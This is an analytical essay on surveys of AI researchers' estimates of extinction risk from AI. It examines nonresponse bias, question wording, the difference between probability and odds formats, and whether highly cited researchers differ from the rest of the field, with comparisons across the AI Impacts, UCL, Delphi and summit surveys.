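In the survey, 2,637 people, or 95% of participants, answered a question about extinction. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three versions, which received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers. Some critics think that only a few people answered, but the figure of 1,321 covers just one version. Answers are missing from only about 5% of participants, and 97% answered the separate question about extremely bad outcomes.

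About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

Unlike in 2023, dropouts could have changed the median in the 2022 survey, because only 73% of participants finished it. If the missing 27% had all been the least worried, the median among everyone who started would be at about the 31st percentile of the recorded answers, which was probably between 1% and 5% for the main extinction question. Nothing suggests that so many people left because they were less worried.

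Completion rates are also weak evidence about people who never started. Grace argues that if sceptics often stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more of the sceptics who did take part would have quit when they reached those questions. This argument has some force, but a person ten minutes into a questionnaire and about to earn $50 has a reason to continue that someone reading the invitation doesn't have, even if both dislike the questions equally.

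In the 2023 survey, 492 people answered nothing, 15% of everyone who opened it. They could see up to three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the risk negligible, adding them to the respondents would reduce the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. But people abandon web surveys for many other reasons, so the real effect is surely much smaller.

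### Were the respondents unusually interested in AI risk?

Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part. Some have written to check that their colleagues received an invitation. But she says there are too few of them to affect the results.

The survey gives a rough upper limit on the number of safety researchers among its respondents. Asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% of participants chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as having a particular interest in the subject. Nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer. Even if everyone who chose it gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them all would not change the median, because 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%.

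The 10.3% figure is less reassuring about bias from interest in general. Another large group said they had thought about the subject "a lot". Together the two groups include 1,113 people, about two in five respondents, and their median answer to the extinction question was 9%. If such people were much more willing to respond than their colleagues, removing only the keenest 10.3% would not correct the result.

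Grace has better evidence from the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because of strong feelings about it, so people who were already very worried can't be the reason the median is as high as 5%.

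The comparison is weaker on two other points. It covers only the median, which is hard to shift because so many respondents answered 5%, and not the mean or the share who gave 10% or more. It also cannot detect missing sceptics. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly may well have given it little thought and deleted the email for that reason. Those who had thought little about it but still answered would then be more worried than those who had thought little and didn't answer.

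Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. This comparison is best ignored, because the same paper also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. If 71% of them had answered above 10%, their median would be above 10% too. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave 10% or more.

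Participants' other answers don't suggest that many of them were alarmed activists, though the sample could still lean moderately towards worried people. More than half (55%) said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% chose faster than the current speed and 35% chose slower. The share who had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI might arrive was about the same in 2023 (7.6%) as in 2016 (8%), even though the topic had become far more prominent.

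### Sceptics who stayed away

Thomas Dietterich did not answer the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions presupposed an existential threat. His is still the clearest known case of an opinion causing nonresponse. Grace replies that the survey is less about extinction than this objection implies. About half of the participants considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and the question specifically about extinction came near the end. This description of the questionnaire is accurate, but Dietterich's answers are still missing, and the effect on the result depends on how many others declined for the same reason.

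In the 2024 survey, the organisers added a link for people to quickly explain why they did not want to take part. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace mentions that this could mean around 10% of non-respondents had this motive, but thinks even that is unlikely. Two out of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%, and people who click on such a link are not a random sample of those who ignore a survey.

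We can still calculate how many principled refusals would change the result if we assume that every refuser would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that all other non-respondents think like the respondents. If refusers are 10% of non-respondents, they are 8.5% of everyone invited. The share giving at least 5% then falls from 57.8% to 52.9%, and the median does not change. The median drops below 5% once about 16% of non-respondents, or 2,500 people, are refusers. The median on the main extinction question would fall to 1% only if nearly 40% of non-respondents were refusers who put the risk at 1% or less.

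A related objection is that sceptics might ignore the invitation because they recognise AI Impacts, which is well known among people who worry about AI. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including the University of Oxford, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. Before reminders, every combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9%. She describes this as an attempt to raise the response rate, not a careful experiment.

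Similar response rates don't rule out bias, though, because a logo could attract 50 worried people and put off 50 sceptics, which would shift the answers without changing the rate. A better test would compare the opinions of people who were sent different logos, with many more invitations for each logo.

Grace's other arguments do concern opinions. The median was already 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. In 2023 the survey expanded from two venues to six, which brought in many authors who had never received it, and their answers resembled those of authors at the original two. Recognition should be greatest among people who studied in the United States, yet people who studied in Asia gave the higher median. In 2024, only four participants mentioned Grace by name in their written comments. None of this is conclusive, but a large effect of recognition would probably have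 shown up in at least one of these comparisons.

Some critics suspect that funders influenced the results. The funders were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend around $100,000 on payments to reduce bias if the team wanted biased results. The organisers also published the questions and anonymised answers, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but they can't check who didn't respond.

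### How strong would the selection have to be?

All these checks provide indirect evidence about how much more likely worried researchers were to answer than unworried ones. The sensitivity formula derived earlier gives how large that difference would have to be to change a result. If a share s of respondents hold a view, its holders make up only half of everyone invited if they were s / (1 − s) times as likely to answer as the rest. Because the median divides people in half, the same expression shows how much selection it would take to move the median past a given value.

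On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if those people were about 1.4 times (57.8 / 42.2) as likely to answer as everyone else. With an overall response rate of 15%, 17.3% of them would have answered, compared with 12.7% of the others. A difference of that size is plausible, so the distinction between a median of 5% and one of, say, 3% deserves little weight.

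Bringing the median down to 1% would take a much larger difference in response rates. On the main extinction question, Grace and colleagues report that the lower and upper quartiles are 19 percentage points apart. Since people answer in round numbers, the quartiles are almost certainly 1% and 20%. At least a quarter of respondents therefore answered 1% or less, and at most three quarters answered more. For the true median to be 1%, people above 1% would have to be up to 75 / 25 = 3 times as likely to respond as people at or below it. At a ratio of 3, 22.5% of the more worried half of the field would have responded, compared with 7.5% of the less worried half.

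Three is an upper limit because the quartiles don't show how many respondents answered exactly 1%. If 30% answered 1% or less, a ratio of 2.3 would be enough, and if 35% did, a ratio of 1.9 would be.

| Change in the result | Who would have to be more willing to answer | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Median for an extremely bad outcome falls below 5% | people who gave 5% or more | 1.4 |
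| Median for extinction falls to 1% | people who gave more than 1% | up to 3 |
| Median for extinction rises to 10% | people who gave less than 10% | 1.1 |
| Majority for more safety research disappears | people who want more of it | 2.3 |

Selection could also have gone the other way, with more worried researchers less likely to answer. Busy researchers who find the subject upsetting, or who do not want their employer associated with it, might have skipped the survey. On the main extinction question, 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If researchers who would put it below 10% were even 1.13 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true median is 10%.

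A ratio of 3 would far exceed the differences that Grace and colleagues found on the traits they looked up, but opinions about a survey's subject can affect participation more than gender or region do. In the Facebook vaccine survey, the ratio eventually reached at least 2.1, though not from nonresponse alone. It is easy to believe that selection was strong enough for the median among all AI authors to be 2% or 3%. A median of 1% would require stronger avoidance of the survey by the unworried, or much greater enthusiasm for it among the worried, than anyone has found so far.

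The worry would not disappear even in the extreme case where everyone who put the chance of extinction above 1% was three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The median for the whole field would be 1%, but the mean would still be about 11%, because half the field would have an average answer above 20%. About 31% of the field would still give extinction at least a 10% chance. If instead the people who gave at least 10% were three times as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be 23%.

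Nonresponse therefore poses the least threat to the finding that a substantial minority of these authors put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. It could much more easily overturn the claim that the typical author puts that chance at 5%.

### Unweighted figures, and what higher payments would add

Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias but did not correct for it. Their published medians, means and percentages count every answer equally. Weighting by gender, region and employer would be possible, but it would change little and would not correct for any tendency of people with certain opinions to respond more often. They also do not report comparing early with late answers or following up with a random sample of non-respondents.

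Grace suggests a further test in which some people are paid far more than $50. Comparing the paid and unpaid groups from the 2023 pilot would be a small version of this test. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that each group had 1,003 addresses. But even at a 15% response rate, each would supply only about 150 answers, and a difference of less than 11 points between them could be chance. A new experiment would need a bigger difference in response rates between its groups.

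If AI Impacts offered 500 randomly chosen authors $200 each to answer the same version of the extinction question, and 40% did, the 200 answers would cost $40,000. In the extreme case described above, the usual $50 gets answers from 7.5% of the people at or below 1% and 22.5% of the people above it, so 75% of respondents are above 1%. If $200 raised those response rates to 30% and 50%, 62.5% of respondents would be above 1%. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect that 12.5-point drop.

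If the better-paid group gave the same answers as everyone else, that would be evidence against strong selection but would not rule it out, because the higher payment might have raised response rates by the same factor among people with different views. To tell these cases apart, the organisers would have to offer several different amounts, or keep contacting the remaining non-respondents until nearly all of them had answered at least the question about extinction.

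## Why do other broad surveys give different pictures?

In the 2023 survey of conference authors, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad was 5%. Other recent surveys seem to contradict this, some making AI researchers look much less worried and others much more. Only about 3% of the researchers in the University College London (UCL) survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. A panel of 272 experts thought that most of 24 listed AI risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. At a summit on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%.

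Two surveys can disagree because the organisers invited different people, different people chose to answer, or the questions were different. If the questions differ enough, the results can look contradictory even when all the respondents hold the same beliefs.

### Who answered the University College London survey

O’Donovan and colleagues started from 43,325 papers submitted to four AI categories of arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516. It sent two reminders and did not pay respondents. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team then excluded the fifth of finished questionnaires in which the respondent had not clicked "yes" on the consent form, leaving 4,260.

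Katja Grace criticised this survey in the AI Impacts *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey, and that outsiders could not check how the team had chosen its survey population. She also wrote that a fifth of completed surveys had apparently been thrown out and that there was no sign of effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. The UCL team's paper, published the following March, addresses some of these criticisms by giving the arXiv categories, the dates and the reason for the exclusions. The team also sent two reminders to get more answers. But it describes no comparison with non-respondents and no weighting, and it accepts that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

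Grace's comparison of 4% with 15% also overstates the gap, because the two rates count different things. The table compares the surveys at the same stages.

| | UCL, 2024 | Conference authors, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 18,459 |
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 17.7% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | about 14.3% |
| Counted in the results | 4.3% | 15% |

At each stage, the conference authors took part at more than twice the rate. Their $50 and extra reminders probably explain much of the difference. O'Donovan and colleagues note that another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, had a response rate of about 8%, close to their own 7.6%.

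Researchers in China seem underrepresented among the respondents, given how much AI research the country produces. Of those who named the country where they worked, 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The questionnaire was available only in English. In the 2023 survey, people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than people who had studied in Europe or North America, so more answers from China might have raised the share of respondents worried about extinction.

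But missing answers are unlikely to explain why so few people named existential risk. Suppose researchers who would have named it were only a third as likely to respond as everyone else. By the sensitivity formula used earlier, their true share would be just under 10%, instead of the 3.4% the team reports. Everyone else would have to be 28 times as likely to respond for their true share to be half the field. The exclusions matter even less. If 10% of the excluded people had named existential risk, including them would have raised the figure to only 4.7%.

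### What it takes to be among the 3%

The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team tried sorting the answers with software, but this proved unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

The answers are split among so many categories that each has a small share. The largest, malicious use, has 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk comes sixteenth with 3.4%, which is still above the category average of about 2.7%. The "only 3%" figure therefore reflects how finely the team divided the answers almost as much as how little researchers worry about existential risk.

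The team counted alignment and control (4%) and disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk, although the extinction question in the 2023 survey covers permanent disempowerment, and one version of it concerns failure to control AI. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may be in more than one. The share that concerns catastrophe may be lower still, because a worry about control does not have to involve catastrophe. One respondent in the alignment and control category, for example, worried about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shared our interests. Merging categories would raise the totals for other concerns too. O'Donovan and colleagues put the share of answers that mention malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use at nearly 25%.

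A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, yet name misinformation as her biggest worry. She is sure that AI-generated misinformation is already distorting elections in her country, and she sees it every day. These two answers are consistent, but they place her differently in the two surveys. She would not be among the 3.4% in the UCL survey, while her 5% estimate would have been exactly the median in the 2023 survey.

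If she had ranked her worries by expected deaths, she would probably have named extinction, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. But the question doesn't specify how to rank worries, and most people don't do it by multiplying probabilities by deaths.

The two results are compatible, but the same population would produce both only if many people gave extinction a substantial probability and still named another worry. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the main extinction question gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. If the UCL respondents had the same beliefs, at least 93% of those who thought it that likely must have named some other worry. Counting the alignment and disempowerment categories as well lowers that minimum to 82%. That's possible, but it would be surprising for so few people to mention something they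 thought had at least a one-in-ten chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity. Perhaps the broader arXiv list includes more people who give low probabilities, or perhaps many of those who typed 10% did not hold that belief very firmly.

Other answers suggest that researchers combine worry with optimism. In the UCL survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. In Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 people, 41% belonged to a group that saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive. A headline could accurately describe this group as either enthusiastic or concerned.

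Survey results also depend on how many respondents expect AGI. About half of the UCL respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment worried 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype worried 2% and 10% respectively. A survey that reaches more people who expect AGI will therefore find more concern about extinction, though on this question the difference would be only a few percentage points.

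### Should surveys ask for probabilities?

The UCL team chose not to ask its respondents for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as able to see the future. They also argue that asking about the chance of extinction fixes in advance which danger matters and leaves no room for respondents who think about risk differently. They cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If so, a precise figure from insiders overstates what they know. Karanam, from the same team, values researchers' views for showing how they perceive risks now, not for any power to predict.

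AI Impacts concedes much of this. Grace writes in the *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they are often a better reason for urgent, dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. But she gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That would be very reassuring if true, but even rough guesses are enough to refute it. Second, a government deciding whether to speed AI up or regulate it already relies on some guess about the future, and she would rather it used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

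Her first reason seems the right standard for judging the question, since a probability question is useful for finding out whether people think a danger is negligible. An open question can't show this, but it is better for discovering concerns the organisers did not think of, such as hype, the subject of 5.1% of answers.

Whether probabilities hide disagreement depends on how they are reported. In 2023, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction at about 1% or less and another quarter at about 20% or more, but readers who see only "5%" can't tell how divided the field is. Even the full results don't show how certain each respondent was, since one might type 5% with some confidence and another for lack of a better idea.

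The UCL survey only weakly supports the claim that people closest to AI are the most uncertain. It mainly compares AI researchers with the British public, and on the use of training data, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Uncertainty about what companies should be allowed to do is different from uncertainty about where the technology is going, but the result hardly shows that insiders are less sure.

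### A million deaths or $100 billion

The most alarming recent figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The team included researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. For each of 24 kinds of risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years.

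The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level if governments and companies continued their existing practices. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, and at 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five risks were still above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

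These numbers are not comparable with estimates of extinction, because the thresholds for a catastrophe are much lower. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening humanity's survival. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. US government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and at that rate $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

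Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify. They also say that a permanent authoritarian regime, one of their examples of intangible catastrophe, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who both answered 15% could have had very different events in mind.

The imagined researcher from the UCL example could easily have joined this panel. She might give a 15% chance to a cyberattack that costs over $100 billion by 2030, and a negligible chance to extinction by the same date. The study's figures only put an upper limit on the panel's probability of extinction. Extinction within five years would count as catastrophic, so to be consistent, the panel's average probability that dangerous capabilities cause it must be somewhere between zero and 21.5%.

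The other differences don't all shift the figures in the same direction. The five-year limit should make the Delphi figures lower than answers to the main 2023 extinction question, which had no deadline. But the Delphi figures are means, so they are better compared with the 2023 mean of 16.2% than with the median of 5%.

The 18 risks are plainly not independent, so we can't calculate an overall chance of catastrophe from their separate probabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could make either more likely. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If instead the same few events account for most of the probability, the overall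 chance might not be much more than the 21.5% for the single risk.

The panel is also not a sample of AI researchers. Its named members include philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and many co-authored the paper. The panel may be better informed about particular dangers than the typical conference author, but its average rating depends on whom the organisers recruited. Over repeated rounds, experts' ratings can converge because they persuade each other or because dissenters drop out. Comparing the first and last ratings of only those people who completed every round would distinguish these explanations.

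Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what the experts believe and use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across that level, so "18 of 24" shouldn't be read as a count of imminent catastrophes. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than their exact probabilities, since the experts judged them all on the same scale. The risk to AI welfare is the one clear exception, because the scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves. Several experts also said that their ratings of this risk reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of how important the risk was.

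### A majority for slowing down

In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, and said that unease about its pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The nearest question in the 2023 survey of conference authors seems to show much less support. In that survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38% said that faster progress would. The two results don't establish that opinion has shifted sharply in three years, though it may have, given how much more capable the systems have become. Frontier development is only a part of AI research, done mostly by a few companies. A researcher could want those companies to slow down and the rest of the field, including her own work, to speed up. The 2023 question was also about the outlook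 at different speeds, not about what anyone should do.

"Slowing or stopping" also covers a wide range of views. It groups someone who wants slightly longer safety tests before each release with someone who wants a permanent ban, though the two would disagree about almost every actual policy.

Nonresponse can also easily overturn a result of "more than half". If 55% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping, the majority among everyone invited would disappear if supporters were 1.22 times as likely to answer as the rest, for instance if 11% of supporters and 9% of everyone else answered. So the response rate and any non-respondent comparison matter more here than for the 3.4% in the UCL survey, which no plausible amount of selection would turn into a majority. Readers also need to know which list the organisers invited people from and the exact options they offered. Without this information,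 the figure is a reason to think that support for slowing down is common among AI researchers, but not a measurement of how common it is.

### Nearly the same question, put to different people

Before a summit on existential security in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest published answer was 5%, the same as the typical conference author's.

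This time the wording of the question can't explain much of the gap. One version of the question in the 2023 survey asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The summit's question set a somewhat earlier deadline, which should have lowered the estimates. Some of the gap may reflect what happened in AI during the more than two years between the surveys, but the main cause is surely who attended the summit. It was a small event for people who lead work on existential risk. Someone who thought the risk negligible would be unlikely to choose that career, be invited, or want to go.

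The pattern is similar but weaker among the conference authors. Those who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, and those who had thought about them a lot gave 9%. The summit poll can't show whether studying the subject makes people worried or worried people choose to study it, because each person answered it only once, after choosing the field.

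Even in this group, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Part of that spread comes from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 2023 question asks about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, which leaves less room for such differences but doesn't remove them.

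The organisers warned that the sample was self-selected and probably leaned towards concern. People in the field also objected that the invitations favoured one circle within AI safety and that other groups who worry about extinction had few representatives. The poll is still useful for finding out what people close to that circle think, but it is misleading to quote its 25% figure as the view of "AI experts" without saying which ones.

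### Percentages and odds

All of these estimates depend on people turning a vague sense of danger into a number, and there is some evidence that they can't do this consistently. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues mentioned earlier, answering in the form "1 in X" after seeing example odds cut college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of almost a million. A cut that large would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into about 1 in 20 million.

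This could happen in two ways. First, the percentages could be too high because people who type a percentage tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Writing "1 in 10 million" takes no more effort than writing "1 in 10", so the odds format makes very small chances easier to express. Second, the odds could be too low because the examples pulled the answers down. Someone who has just read the odds of a freak accident may pick a number near them without having any firm opinion about AI.

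The AI Impacts *FAQ* addresses the worry this creates for surveys of researchers, that someone who types 5% might mean something better expressed as 0.01%, or even 0.000001%. If many did, the 5% median would be badly wrong even if everyone had responded. It would also help explain why so few UCL respondents named existential risk, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would naturally worry more about misinformation.

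However, one experiment on college graduates is weak evidence for dividing researchers' answers by a million. AI researchers work with probabilities much more than most graduates do, so the experiment would need to be repeated with them before anyone could use its result as a correction. Their other answers also fit badly with a belief that the risk is one in a million. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, which would be strange if they thought the danger was negligible, although they may have had less extreme dangers in mind.

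The experiment does show that many people have no settled probability for a survey to record. If the same person would say 5% on one form and 1 in 20 million on another, neither answer is a reliable report of what they believe. The difference between a median of 5% and one of 3% then means very little, and a comparison between two groups is reliable only if both used the same answer format.

A survey team could measure how much this affects AI researchers by randomly assigning half of the respondents to type a percentage and half to fill in "1 in X", then randomly choosing half of each group to see example odds first. With 2,800 respondents, each of the four groups would have 700 people. That is enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in the share who put the chance of extinction above 1%, and to tell whether the format or the examples caused it.

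### Asking the same people both questions

What a survey asks affects who answers it, so the causes of disagreement are not fully separate. Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey because many of its questions had what he called, in Scientific American, an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He might have been willing to tell the UCL team what worried him. Someone who thinks about little except extinction might have abandoned the UCL questionnaire, which focused on training data and the public's understanding of AI. If so, each survey lost some of the people whose answers would have brought its results closer to the other's.

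The simplest way to find out why the surveys differ would be to ask the same people both questions. A team could send one vague invitation to a random sample from a single list of authors, then ask everyone for their greatest worry and for the chance of extinction, in random order. The results would show what share of the people who put extinction at 10% or more name something else as their greatest worry. If it is around nine in ten, the UCL figure and the 2023 figures describe the same field, and the difference comes from the questions. If it is closer to half, the two surveys must have reached people with different beliefs, or at least one must have been missing answers from many people who would have changed its result.

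## Do highly cited researchers differ from the rest of the field?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of highly cited and less cited AI researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Several survey teams looked up citation counts, but they used them to check who had answered or to test whether the counts predicted when people expected advanced AI to arrive. That evidence helps show how far a survey's overall result could be off if highly cited researchers didn't answer, but not whether those researchers are more or less worried than everyone else.

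### The same question at the same time

A fair test would ask one group of researchers the same question in the same month and compare their answers by citation count. When separate polls are compared, the result depends heavily on which polls are chosen. The most-cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom polled in 2012–13 gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8%. Authors at AI conferences gave it 7% in 2019, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The most-cited authors look much less worried than the field when compared with the 2022 figure, but slightly more worried when compared with the 2019 figure.

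The conference authors' average doubled between 2019 and 2022, so survey dates and methods can affect results more than whether the respondents are highly cited. The most-cited authors also answered at least six years before any of these conference authors and were asked to assume less capable machines.

Comparing a famous individual with a panel has the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with its expert panel's 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The panel's question covered any catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, a broader category than extinction, so this difference can't explain the panel's lower figure. But one executive's view doesn't show what prominent researchers think in general.

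Müller and Bostrom asked several groups the same question at about the same time. The group most like ordinary researchers was the Greek AI association, whose average answer was 6%. But 26 members of one national association don't represent the rest of the field well.

A fair comparison of the two groups' answers would show whether highly cited researchers hold different views, but not whether the difference has anything to do with being highly cited. In 2023, for example, people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk. If the highly cited group contained a smaller share of them, its estimates could be lower for that reason alone. An analyst would have to adjust for region, age and employer to tell whether being highly cited made a difference.

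### Citations and the date of advanced AI

The best published data on citations concern timing. In the 2016 survey, researchers estimated how many years it would take until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each of the researchers' traits was related to their answers, holding the other traits fixed.

Respondents one standard deviation above average in citations, on a logarithmic scale, expected a wait about 10% shorter, while those one standard deviation above average in seniority (years since starting a PhD) expected a wait about 10% longer. Chance could easily explain both results. Given the published standard error, the true figure for citations could be anywhere from 30% shorter to 17% longer. The regression could detect a large difference, since it showed that people who had studied in North America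 expected nearly three times as long a wait as people who had studied in Asia.

The 2019 survey of conference authors gave a similar result. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran regressions on 289 respondents' forecasts of when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. This time the more cited researchers expected this to happen slightly later, but the association was again well within the range of chance.

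Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the 2016 respondents had fewer citations and less time in the field, and that this went with more optimistic views about timing. The 2016 regression doesn't support that link. Its estimate for citations points in the opposite direction, and neither citations nor seniority was reliably associated with views about timing.

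None of this shows how dangerous highly cited researchers think AI is. Zhang and colleagues also found no reliable association between the date people forecast for advanced AI and whether they expected it to be good or bad for humanity.

That is compatible with a later result from LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe about five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. This result compares each expert's answers under two assumptions, and people can agree that faster progress is more dangerous while differing greatly in how worried they are overall.

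Comparisons between groups on the panel call for similar caution, because two groups could give similar forecasts of timing and still differ widely on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of LEAP members from April and May 2026. Assuming most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050. The median was 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions.

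### Who was missing in 2019

Zhang and colleagues' survey is more informative about which researchers don't answer, because the team used public information to compare all of its respondents with a random sample of 446 nonrespondents.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Typical number of citations (geometric mean) | about 520 | about 850 |
| Currently doing a PhD | 33% | 20% |
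| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |

The difference in h-index is 5.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The typical respondent had about 40% fewer citations than the typical non-respondent, about the same gap as in 2016.

The team also ran a regression to see which traits predicted a response. A one-standard-deviation increase in h-index (roughly 16 points) lowered the chance of being a respondent by 8.3 percentage points. Respondents made up 54% of the people in the regression but only 20% of everyone invited, so among everyone invited this corresponds to a fall in the response rate from about 20% to about 15%. Total citations made no clear difference once the regression accounted for h-index.

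Highly cited people may be more reluctant to answer a first invitation than a later one. Zhang and colleagues also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. Those 84 averaged 2,687 citations in 2016, against 2,729 for the people who didn't reply again. But citation counts vary so much that the margin of error on this difference is nearly 2,000 citations either way, so the comparison is weak evidence.

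The question about long-run outcomes was answered by 373 people, including some of those contacted again. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2% and their mean was 7%. For an outcome that was bad on balance, the median was 10% and the mean 16%. Eleven percent of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good or extremely good. Zhang and colleagues do not divide these answers by h-index or citations. They say they saw no sign of "concerning levels of response bias".

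### How much could the missing researchers change?

That conclusion is reasonable for the overall result, as far as citations are concerned. Here, highly cited researchers are the top fifth of the 2019 list by h-index. If the regression is roughly right, about 13% of them answered, compared with about 21% of everyone else. They would then be 13.2% of respondents instead of 20%, a shortfall of 6.8 percentage points. By the earlier formula for groups that answer at different rates, the error in the overall mean is 0.068 times the difference between the two groups' averages.

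If highly cited researchers put the risk 20 percentage points higher than their colleagues on average, giving them their proper weight would raise the mean from 7% to 8.4%. If they all put it at zero, the mean would fall to 6.4%.

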